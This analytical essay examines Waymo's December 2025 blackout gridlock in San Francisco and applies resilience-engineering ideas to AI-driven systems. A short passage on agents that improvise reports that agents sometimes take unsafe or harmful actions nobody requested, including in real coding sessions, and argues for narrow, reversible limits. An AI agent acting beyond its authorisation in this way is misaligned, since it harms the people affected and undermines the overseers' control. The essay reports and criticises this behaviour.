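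Dark traffic lights were an exception. In a filing to the state utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. If the agent is late to answer, the fallback is to keep waiting, however long that takes.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A substation fire caused the power cut. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Waymo noticed some dark traffic signals as early as noon. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between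 Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
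| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
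| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo resumed service the next day. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so most crossings evidently went well.

The number of stalled cars is less certain. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The authority seems to have mistaken stops for vehicles. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

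The rest required someone to retrieve the car manually, which SFCTA says happened at least 63 times. Waymo told KQED, for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that its own staff or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two more cars. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and thinks this is an undercount because city staff were too busy to record everything. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six reported on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

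Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records only partly support this, because firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m. and dispatchers began phoning Waymo at about 3 p.m. The surge at 5 p.m. probably explains the worst of the blockage.

### The hotline

Waymo has a telephone line for first responders who need a car moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, although the large majority of those had nothing to do with driverless cars.

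According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that the surge of requests that delayed its answers to the cars also slowed its hotline. This was a common-cause failure, since the hotline is the backup for cars that can't get themselves moving, and the surge overloaded it when those cars most needed it.

There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

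### Whether 70 agents were enough

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number on duty on 20 December may have been different. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,500 requests arrive at once and each takes 30 seconds. That is 45,000 seconds of work, which 70 agents would finish in almost 11 minutes. The average car would wait a little over five minutes.

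The actual stops were spread over 11 hours, and 1,500 cars could not have sent requests at once because only 829 were in the area. If all 829 had sent requests together, the agents would have needed about six minutes to answer them.

Over a longer period, the same assumptions imply shorter delays than seem to have occurred, so at least one of them must be wrong. At 30 seconds a request, 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour. Even if the cars had requested confirmation at all 7,000 dark signals, the agents could have answered them in 50 minutes. The cars may have sent several requests for each crossing, or an agent may have needed minutes instead of seconds to assess a chaotic junction. Many agents were probably busy with other cities or lacked the certification that Waymo requires for each type of request. If only 20 agents were available and each answer took two minutes, they could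 have handled 600 requests an hour.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that another possible cause is an inadequate system for sorting and assigning requests. He says he has seen such systems elsewhere in the industry, and that they can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents would alone.

Waymo has the numbers that would settle this but has kept most of them confidential. In its letter to Markey, it withheld how often its cars request help and how many cars there are per agent on duty, saying that competitors would benefit from the information. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, the company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity. It had also claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but later released it voluntarily.

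Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match it. But a blackout can cause hundreds of cars to send the same request within an hour, which ordinary staffing formulas don't account for. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disasters.

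### What turned a power cut into a blockage

Waymo blames an over-cautious rule on confirmation requests. The company had introduced the requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. An unnecessary request does little harm when the fleet is small and an agent is free, but the rule did not account for the congestion that requests add during a large outage.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the blockage an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic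 failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

These accounts are compatible, since a rule that produces too many requests and a team too small to handle them cause the same queue. The disagreement is over whether Waymo should have anticipated the problem. Waymo calls the outage a novel challenge, but Cummings told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that it was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. She seems to be right, especially as Waymo had already experienced smaller outages and knew how many cars it had added since.

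Some experts suspected that the mobile network was to blame. Axios reports that the outage knocked out cellular service, which could have cut the cars off from the agents. Later evidence makes this unlikely to have been the main cause. Waymo says the agents' answers came late, and nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on. In its letter, Waymo also claims that a car that loses contact can continue to a suitable place and pull over. However, Waymo is the only source for what happened inside its system, and poor reception on some streets could have added to the delays.

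If the cars had pulled over before asking for help, the backlog would mostly have made passengers late and would not have blocked an ambulance. A passenger told Fortune (2025) that his car stopped without notice in front of a busy junction with dead traffic lights, a minute from his destination. Other cars stopped in the middle of the junction. Cars can't always pull over on a crowded street, and these cars couldn't know how long the answer would take. But it would have helped if each car had looked for a space at the kerb after waiting for a set time.

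Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over. Waymo, however, presents its cars as fully autonomous. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front is last in the queue for a human agent, the cars behind it stay stuck even after an agent answers them.

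Waymo's decision to keep operating until 5:55 p.m. also contributed. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that the company wanted riders to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. PG&E had also expected power to return sooner than it did. Once rides are suspended, the cars still have to drive to a depot or find somewhere to park, often through the same dark junctions. This may be why the reports peaked after the suspension, and it strengthens Koopman's argument for stopping early. If Waymo had suspended rides at 3 p.m., when its own buildings were losing power, it would have had two hours to clear the streets before the surge.

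The confirmation rule and the practice of having cars wait in the lane probably mattered more than the number of agents. In the illustration with 1,500 requests, doubling the team to 140 would still leave some cars standing for more than five minutes. Removing the confirmation rule would leave no cars waiting for an agent, but it would reduce safety somewhat.

### What the remedies fix and what they risk

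Waymo's main remedy is to mark a blacked-out region for its cars, which it can now do, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights there, as Jain put it in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had defended Waymo and argued for letting the cars proceed without this remote check.

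Marking the outage prevents requests, so it works even when every agent is busy. The danger is that cars will cross without a human check while police are directing traffic by hand and other drivers are confused. If the check prevented one collision in every 10,000 crossings, 7,000 unchecked crossings would cause 0.7 more collisions on average. The true rate could be far lower, but Waymo has not published one. Agents also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

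Waymo has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which gives managers more time if someone acts on it. On 20 December, the city's phone calls could have served as an alarm two hours before the surge.

Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems. Triage could put a car that blocks a fire engine ahead of one that is running late, which would reduce the worst harm without hiring more staff. The other cars would then wait longer, and a ranking mistake could leave an ambulance stuck behind a low-priority car. Good ranking also depends on knowing where the emergencies are. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software, but Cooper couldn't commit to this at the hearing.

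More staff would help with any kind of surge, including unforeseen ones. Cooper said that Waymo had improved its ability to add people during major incidents, but gave no numbers. Agents who work only in emergencies may be out of practice, and agents cannot help cars that have lost their connection.

Zoox, a rival company, limits demand on its agents instead. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy they are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This should cost less than employing enough agents for the worst day, but it leaves people with fewer ways to travel during an emergency. The policy also has to take effect before the queue forms, because cars already on the road will keep requesting help.

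### New rules and another gridlock

Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote agents, and all of them refused to disclose how often the agents intervene. The refusals matter because nobody outside a company can work out how many agents it needs without that figure. The office's report also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, where the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way instead of 150. The extra tenth of a second made no practical difference during the blockage, because cars waited for minutes.

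California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give local officials an electronic way to keep cars out of emergency areas, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Police can also cite a company for its cars' moving violations, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. These provisions directly address the hotline failure, but a company that answers within 30 seconds could still take 40 minutes to move the car.

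Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, and Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock. News Anyway reports that the stalled cars trapped shuttle buses carrying people home. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that some cars ran out of battery power and that tow trucks, another backup, took hours to reach them through the same traffic. Dark signals were not the reported cause this time, so marking an outage would have made no difference.

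On 8 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to the main developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. News Anyway quotes the agency as saying that such scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". Cummings had made a similar point in December.

### Testing a fleet for surges

Later in July, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary to make companies prove that their fleets can cope with major disruptions before deploying them at scale. Companies would have to show they could clear disabled cars from traffic quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and withstand surges in traffic and demand. Waymo answered that its cars had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches. This evidence is relevant, but a planned event with working traffic lights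 is an easier test than a blackout.

The city had already asked the utilities regulator for emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them. Koopman had proposed mock disaster drills at Waymo's own test sites. Neither kind of exercise needs to block a street. A company could send its agents simulated requests in the pattern of 20 December, then double the number of cars, close one of its agent centres, and have dispatchers phone the hotline at the same time. The test would need to measure the longest time any car would block a lane, because the average could be short even if one car held up an ambulance. This would test the agents and their queue, but testing the mobile network, kerb space and tow trucks would require an exercise on real roads.

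California's SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 according to GovBuddy (2026), sets standards for remote agents and for local technicians who deal with stranded cars. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, explains that earlier law didn't require companies to send anybody to the scene. A CalMatters summary of the bill includes a duty to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, although the final text may differ.

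Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the bill replaces performance-based requirements with arbitrary prescriptions. The objection has some force for remote assistance. A capacity rule favours companies that answer more questions from their cars, while a limit on how long a car may block a road would let companies choose between using more remote agents and making cars that ask for help less often. California is also adopting something like that limit. Moon's (2026) *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* reports penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes, and the ambulance on 20 December was delayed for 40 minutes.

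### The restrictions of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. If these cars didn't request help, their failure was the opposite of December's, because they were too confident when they should have deferred. Training cars to request help less often could make such errors more common, so a regulator would need to test for both kinds of failure.

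A week later, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and more Waymo cars got stuck. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service at about 11 a.m., after cars had started getting stuck. Before the next storms, on 23 November, it paused at 4 a.m. and told riders that it would return as the weather improved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Koopman had called for early suspension like this, and it is a sensible fallback when there is a forecast. An earthquake would come without a forecast, so hundreds of cars could be on the road when the power failed.

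## Where the comparison with resilience engineering holds and where it fails

Resilience engineering is mostly about events that come without a forecast, such as earthquakes. Its researchers have usually studied people, such as hospital staff, firefighters and the engineers who keep large websites running. Some of their ideas apply well to a system in which an AI model makes most decisions, but others apply only to the people around the model.

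### Four meanings of resilience

David Woods, who criticised levels of automation with Dekker in 2002, is one of the field's founders. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015), he separated four meanings of the word:

| Meaning | What the system does | Example at the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returns to normal after a disruption | Reviewers clear the backlog from a surge |
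| Robustness | Withstands the disturbances its designers allowed for | A default decides the payments that no reviewer reaches in time |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretches beyond its normal limits when something surprises it | Analysts notice an unknown scam and ask shops to delay delivery |
| Sustained adaptability | Stays able to adapt as conditions keep changing | The company changes its routing, training and staffing over many years as fraud changes |

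Graceful extensibility is the field's most distinctive idea. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls it the opposite of brittleness, which is a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. His full theory, set out in 2018, consists of ten "proto-theorems" based on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Every system therefore has limits and will sooner or later meet events beyond them, when it will need to find new resources, responses and priorities. The theory is also meant to explain why some systems adapt repeatedly, while others adapt at first and collapse when the environment changes again (Surfing Complexity, *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change*, 2021).

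Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, describes resilience as four abilities: responding to events, monitoring for signs of trouble, learning from experience and anticipating future events. These abilities fit the definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* of a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and keep performing as required. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, gives a slightly different list, with synchronising the work of different groups in place of monitoring.

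At the payment company, reviewers respond to doubtful cases, auditors monitor the model, analysts learn from past frauds and a manager anticipates the holiday season. The model responds to each payment and gives a confidence figure, but it usually learns nothing between updates and does not anticipate the holiday season. The comparison with resilience engineering therefore works best for the people, model and procedures together. People who call the model itself resilient usually mean only that it is robust.

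### Why a reliable system can still be brittle

*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its mission under stated conditions for a given time. This definition leaves out unstated conditions and anything that happens after a failure. The paper argues that a system designed for maximum reliability may be efficient in normal operation but brittle when something unexpected happens. A flexible system's extra parts and connections, however, may make small failures more common.

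The share of cases that get a correct decision in time can hide brittleness too, because it is an average. Suppose one day in a hundred brings a surprise. A lean company decides 95% of its cases correctly and on time on ordinary days but only 40% on the surprising day, while a more flexible company manages 94% and 80%. The lean company's average is 94.5% and the flexible company's is 93.9%. The lean company is better if every error does the same harm whenever it happens, but the flexible one is better if a day on which most decisions are wrong or late could ruin the company.

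Woods thinks this trade-off is general. He argues that as systems become larger and more interconnected, their average performance improves but large collapses make up a larger share of their failures. He cites a mathematical result by Carlson and Doyle on systems that are robust to the disturbances their designers expected and fragile to others. This supports the direction of the argument, but a company can't use it to decide how much average performance to give up without its own estimate of how often surprises happen and how much they cost.

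### Three ways to fail

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns, which they illustrate with urban firefighting and crisis management.

Decompensation means running out of capacity to keep up as problems multiply. The San Francisco blockage looks like an example because the cars sent requests faster than agents answered them, but Waymo hasn't published enough data to show that all its agents were busy. Smith considered it possible that a poor system for assigning requests left some agents idle, in which case Waymo had spare capacity it failed to use.

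Woods (2019) reports that fire commanders who request more crews only once they definitely need them get those crews too late. Commanders therefore keep a tactical reserve and avoid having everyone busy at once. The payment company has the same problem on a shorter timescale. If its deferral rate triples, the wait reaches ten minutes about seven minutes into the surge, long before extra reviewers could arrive. Calling reviewers earlier means acting on weaker evidence, and each false alarm would cost $800 if ten people came in for two hours.

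Parts of a system work at cross-purposes when each does what makes sense for its own task but together they defeat a larger goal. Fire crews do this when they aim their hoses at each other from opposite sides of a building. This pattern best fits what happened in San Francisco. Waiting for an agent's confirmation was a sensible precaution for a car's own crossing, but the stopped car could block an ambulance. Waymo wanted its riders to reach their destinations, while the city needed clear streets. More agents would have shortened the waits but would not have settled which goal came first.

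The remaining pattern is keeping outdated behaviour after conditions have changed. Waymo's confirmation rule fits this pattern because it dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. But people can call almost any rule outdated once it has failed, so the diagnosis is more convincing if there was a sign beforehand that the rule needed changing. Waymo had such a sign for its hotline, which had already failed the city's dispatchers in June. For the confirmation rule, it had only the growth of its own fleet, from which it could have calculated how many requests a large outage would produce.

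All three patterns fit this event, but they would not fit every event equally well. They would have explained much less if a dead mobile network had been the main cause, because the blockage would then have been mostly an equipment failure. The patterns are probably more useful for raising questions before an event than for explaining it afterwards. A company can ask how long it would take to get more help, which of its teams could obstruct each other, and which of its rules date from when it was smaller.

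### Which parts of a routing system carry over

Spare reviewers are the closest match to the margin for surprise that Woods describes. He defines saturation as the point where current demands have used up a system's "capacity for maneuver", and a team's utilisation measures something similar. But utilisation reflects only how many cases reviewers can take, and a surprise may require them to do something other than review more cases.

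Suppose two review teams are both at 80% utilisation when a fraud ring starts using a new type of foreign card. The model approves 100 payments an hour from these cards, 60 of them fraudulent. Reviewers on the first team can only approve or block single payments. They could use their spare capacity to check 20 of these an hour, which would find about 12 frauds and stop 11. Only the second team can stretch beyond its spare capacity, because its analyst has authority to hold every payment of this type. An hour's hold could stop all 60 frauds, which would have cost $6,000. It would also delay 40 honest payments, at a cost of $80.

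Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) argue in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that detecting a problem has little value if nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. They add that a team can look well coordinated and still be fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist. They draw on other people's studies and acknowledge that most of these measured how well people did a task with AI rather than how well they coped with disruption.

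Giving analysts the authority to stop payments is risky, because one who misreads a coincidence could stop a shop's sales for a day. Woods says that pressure to follow rules suppresses initiative, but that undirected initiative leads people to work at cross-purposes. A reasonable compromise is to let any analyst hold a type of payment for half an hour and require a manager's approval to extend the hold. Spare reviewers are therefore comparable to a margin for surprise only if they have the skill to recognise something new and the authority to act on it.

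Redundancy carries over from resilience engineering only to the extent that the checkers make different errors. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents involving automation. One finding was that a complicated set of automated systems can hide connections that turn designed backups into a single point of failure. A second copy of a fraud model has the same weakness. It adds capacity, because it can handle half the payments when there are too many for one copy, but it will misjudge a new scam exactly as the original does.

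A fallback that a company writes in advance provides robustness against problems the company foresaw. A default can take over when reviewers are late, for example, but it does not protect against a fraud ring that delays them on purpose unless somebody foresaw that too. Waymo's remedy of marking a blacked-out area also provides robustness, but it did not help on the Fourth of July, when the traffic signals were working.

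Fallbacks are still worth maintaining, because a default that handles the expected part of an emergency leaves people free to deal with the unexpected part. Woods also counts continuing with a plan as adaptation, as long as someone keeps checking whether the plan still fits. A fallback therefore contributes to extensibility only if a person has the job of watching it and the power to replace it. Liu and colleagues point out that this person may be busy elsewhere at the critical moment, so the company needs a substitute who can do the same.

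The comparison is most misleading when a routing rule changes its threshold under load, because this looks like adaptation. The rule adjusts to the queue, but it relies on accuracy estimates that may be wrong. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate regular purchases. The rule's estimates for such payments are 97% accuracy for the model and 95% for reviewers, so it sends them all to the model, even when the queue is empty. If the model is now right on only 60% and a reviewer who phones the customer is right on 90%, a $4 review would avoid $30 of expected errors. But the rule still uses the old estimates, so no change in the congestion price would send these payments to a reviewer.

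Random audits could correct those estimates, and a learning algorithm could then move the threshold without human help. This is better than a fixed rule. People's understanding of the situation may also be wrong, but unlike an algorithm that learns only the accuracy figures, a person can ask whether the audits are sampling the right payments or whether "fraud" still describes what is happening. Threshold rules are therefore good at handling changes in quantities that the designers chose to measure, which Woods would call robustness.

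### Where a model differs from a colleague

Woods takes one of his main warnings from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't detect a mismatch between its model of the world and the actual world. Its action suits the situation it represents but causes harm because the actual situation is different. A deployed AI model may therefore fail to detect when it has reached its limits, and confidence figures help only if they fall when the model meets situations it can't handle reliably.

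Software can detect some kinds of trouble. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested AI agents that control simulated robots doing household tasks. In one experiment, added software watched for problems such as outdated object locations or repeated tool failures and passed hints to the agent's planner. The agents' extra effort after a disruption fell by 43%. But the researchers had chosen which problems to watch for, so the result doesn't show that the agents could recognise a problem nobody had listed. People don't always recognise such problems either; the crew of Air France 447 never realised that their aircraft had stalled. A fair conclusion is that neither people nor models reliably know their limits, but that a person with different information can sometimes see what the model misses.

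Copies of a model also fail together. A hundred human taxi drivers at dark traffic signals would have made different decisions, some of them bad, while Waymo's cars all followed one rule. But Waymo could correct that rule for every car at once with a software update, which is much faster than retraining hundreds of drivers. Companies can reduce the risk of a bad update by sending it to a few cars first, but this wouldn't have exposed the problem in San Francisco. If 5% of the 829 cars in the area had used the confirmation rule, about 41 would have been sending requests, and the agents could probably have kept up. Faults of this kind appear only when many copies act at once, so the company has to look for them by simulating the whole fleet.

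Colleagues can also change their goals together. Woods emphasises reciprocity, in which one team uses some of its limited time to help another that is close to its limit, and trusts that the other will do the same later. During a snowstorm, the heads of fraud and customer service might agree to accept more fraud on small orders so that customers don't wait for hours. But the fraud model will keep using the previous cost for each kind of error until somebody changes it.

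This limit comes mostly from present designs. Engineers can let managers adjust the costs in a routing rule, and agents that use language models can exchange messages about their workloads. Woods expects that better design can make software agents useful partners. He proposes displays that show what each agent will do next, and tests of how well people and agents coordinate after an interruption. But a company may not want software that renegotiates its goals. If the fraud model and a sales agent could together raise the amount of fraud the company accepts, no accountable person would have made that decision. It is safer for people to agree on the change and for the software to carry it out.

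The difference in speed is the hardest to remove. While a reviewer spends six minutes on one case, the model decides another 92. If a faulty update makes it wrong on half of them, there will be 46 errors before the reviewer has finished. In the aviation incidents, Rayo and colleagues found that misbehaving automation could speed events up, and that crews sometimes received control late and abruptly. The incidents show that a person who is nominally available may have too little time to help, but not how often automation prevents trouble, because something had gone wrong in all of them.

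Software can also stop faster than any person can. A company could halt the model automatically if its share of approvals for one type of card suddenly doubled, and could cap the number of such approvals per minute. This addresses the problem of speed well for payments, which can usually wait a little, but less well for a car in traffic and not at all for an aircraft in flight. The automatic stop is also a prewritten fallback, so it reacts only to signs that someone anticipated.

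### Agents that ask for help and improvise

Recent AI agents are less rigid than Wiener's machines. Waymo's cars, for example, can ask people for help, although they asked too often in the blackout and perhaps too rarely on freeways. Designers can build in this ability, but it is useful only if the system asks at the right times and enough people can answer.

The household agents could also change course when stuck. Another experiment added a monitor that detected when an agent was repeatedly waiting or getting the same feedback, then prompted it to try something productive or end the task. A measure of task completion under stress rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but a measure of the effort spent on recovery nearly tripled, from 36.7 to 99.6. The agents finished more of their work by trying harder, which people sometimes call improvisation, but no experiment tested whether they could invent a response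 to an unfamiliar kind of emergency.

Improvisation can also go beyond what anyone has authorised. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* notes that a successful run can include unsafe behaviour that the success rate does not show. Anthropic found unrequested harmful actions in some flagged coding sessions, so the problem exists outside simulations, though this finding does not show how common it is. Woods expects the consequences to grow as companies give more capable agents more authority.

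Human initiative has similar dangers, but a person who oversteps usually affects fewer cases before somebody notices. An agent should therefore have narrower limits than an experienced analyst, and those limits should depend on whether people can undo the action. An agent that detects a possible new scam could hold ten payments and alert an analyst, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite the block rules for every shop. The agent will sometimes fail to stop a fraud it has correctly identified because of these limits, which is acceptable until there is better evidence about its judgment.

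### Attempts to measure resilience

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* compares ten agents on 400 simulated tasks, using three measures besides the success rate. Recovery cost is the extra effort an agent needs to return to acceptable performance after a disruption, relative to the work it had left. Stability is how much small changes in instructions or conditions alter what it does. Stress capacity is the highest level of stress, from 0 to 1, at which its performance stays acceptable. The results for five of the agents show why the success rate alone isn't enough:

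| Agent | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

CoPAL and Reflexion succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion needed almost five times as much effort to recover. No agent was best on every measure, and improving one measure often made another worse. Reducing the effort needed to recover, for example, lowered completion under stress from 0.89 to 0.82.

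The stress capacity figures need more caution. CycleVLA failed at nearly four tasks in five and still scored higher than Reflexion. Part of the reason may be the way the measure combines several requirements, such as progress, recovery cost and safety. It divides performance on each by the minimum acceptable level, so that 1 means just good enough, and then calculates

margin = average of the *K* lowest ratios − 1

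where *K* is at least 2. The stress capacity is the highest stress at which this margin is zero or more. If *K* is 2 and the lowest ratios are 0.8 and 1.3, the margin is +0.05, and the agent passes although it has broken one requirement by 20%. This is a poor way to treat safety, where a good score on something else shouldn't compensate for a violation.

This measures robustness, although the researchers call it a measure of graceful extensibility. They chose the kinds of stress and then increased their severity, whereas Woods is interested in events that don't fit the designers' model. They also left out sustained adaptability because it is hard to observe during a single task. Their measures are useful for choosing between agents that will face known kinds of trouble, but nobody has yet shown that the results carry over from simulated homes to real ones.

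Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, propose a measure for any system with clear requirements. They describe each possible kind of damage by a number from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst considered). The system's "resilience capacity" is the set of all combinations of damage under which it still meets every requirement:

*C* = {*d* in [0, 1]^*n* : every requirement holds under damage *d*}

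Here *n* is the number of kinds of damage, and the volume of *C* is the resilience score. A score near 1 means the system can tolerate nearly all combinations of damage.

At the payment company, let *x* be the share of reviewers who are absent and *y* the increase in deferred cases, where 0 means the usual 80 an hour and 1 means 160. The ten reviewers can keep up if 100 × (1 − *x*) is more than 80 × (1 + *y*). The combinations that satisfy this form a triangle with an area of 0.025, so the company can tolerate 2.5% of all combinations. With 12 reviewers, the figure rises to 8.3%, so 20% more staff more than triples the range of absences and increases in deferred cases that the team can handle.

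However, the score itself means little. If *y* = 1 meant 240 cases an hour instead of 160, the score for ten reviewers would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%, although nothing about the company had changed. The volume also gives every combination equal weight, while a company cares much more about likely ones. A kind of damage that nobody included, such as a fraud ring with a new method, doesn't affect the score. Matei and Zhenirovskyy acknowledge that experts must first identify the kinds of damage and build a model of the system.

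In the paper's own example, a factory with about 110 machines and 40 types of part, testing every combination was impractical. A classifier trained on about 2,600 tested combinations was right on 90% of some 10,800 new ones, compared with 71% for a simpler method. Most of its errors were probably dangerous ones, in which it accepted a combination that would break a requirement. The published tables give a different number of truly acceptable combinations for each classifier, although the test set was the same, so the tables seem to swap two standard measures, precision and recall. If so, about 16% of the combinations classified as acceptable would have broken a requirement. The underlying test was also lenient, because it checked whether average production rates were possible, not whether a workable schedule existed.

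A company can measure brittleness more simply by recording how fast its performance falls near its limits. The ten reviewers, for example, complete fewer timely reviews when deferrals rise from 80 to 95 an hour, but the drop is much smaller if they skip expired cases. This measure also covers only a foreseen kind of stress, but it doesn't depend on how anyone scales the damage, and the company can see from it what to change.

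### Whether the ideas can be tested

Critics of resilience research complain that its central concept is too vague to test. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, cite a review that compared 251 definitions of resilience. Other researchers they cite have called resilience a buzzword or, in terrorism research, a term of "poor scientific status". Some think resilience management adds nothing to ordinary risk management. Paglioni and colleagues, who favour the concept, agree that it is still poorly defined and hard to measure.

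A more specific weakness of Woods's theory is that it can be made to fit any outcome. His "law of fluency" holds that people who adapt well make difficult work look easy, so outsiders don't notice the adaptation. This is plausible, and a manager who sees reviewers looking idle may well miss what they do. But if a quiet month is taken as a sign of hidden adaptation and a disastrous month as a sign of brittleness, no month could count against the theory. Researchers therefore have to observe the adaptation directly, for example by recording what the reviewers did on quiet days.

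Defenders of the theory can answer that its author, Woods, called his propositions proto-theorems and said they needed further empirical work (Moerman, 2022). Moerman's study, a first attempt at that work, compared the propositions with the history of a railway's introduction of new trains. A historical case can show that the concepts help to explain events, but it is a weak test because the researcher already knows the outcome. Woods also cites studies that contrast organisations that adapted with others that collapsed, and a demonstration of his ideas in flight-control software.

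A broader defence is that nobody can list surprises in advance, so a field that studies them can't estimate probabilities as ordinary risk analysis does. In a moderate version of this view, Mentges and colleagues assign specific, foreseeable threats to risk management and treat resilience management as a complement for disruptions that nobody predicted or could avoid. This division of labour seems right, but the field still has to test its advice.

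Researchers could test Woods's theory with surprise exercises, since they can't sample real surprises. They could take review teams with equal staffing and utilisation and give half of them authority to hold whole types of payment. Somebody outside the teams would then design an unfamiliar fraud and measure how many correct decisions each team made in time. The theory predicts that the teams with more authority will do better, and the experiment could show that they don't. If the authority raised the share of surprises that teams handled well from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 40 exercises in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most companies couldn't run that many, but several banks could do so together.
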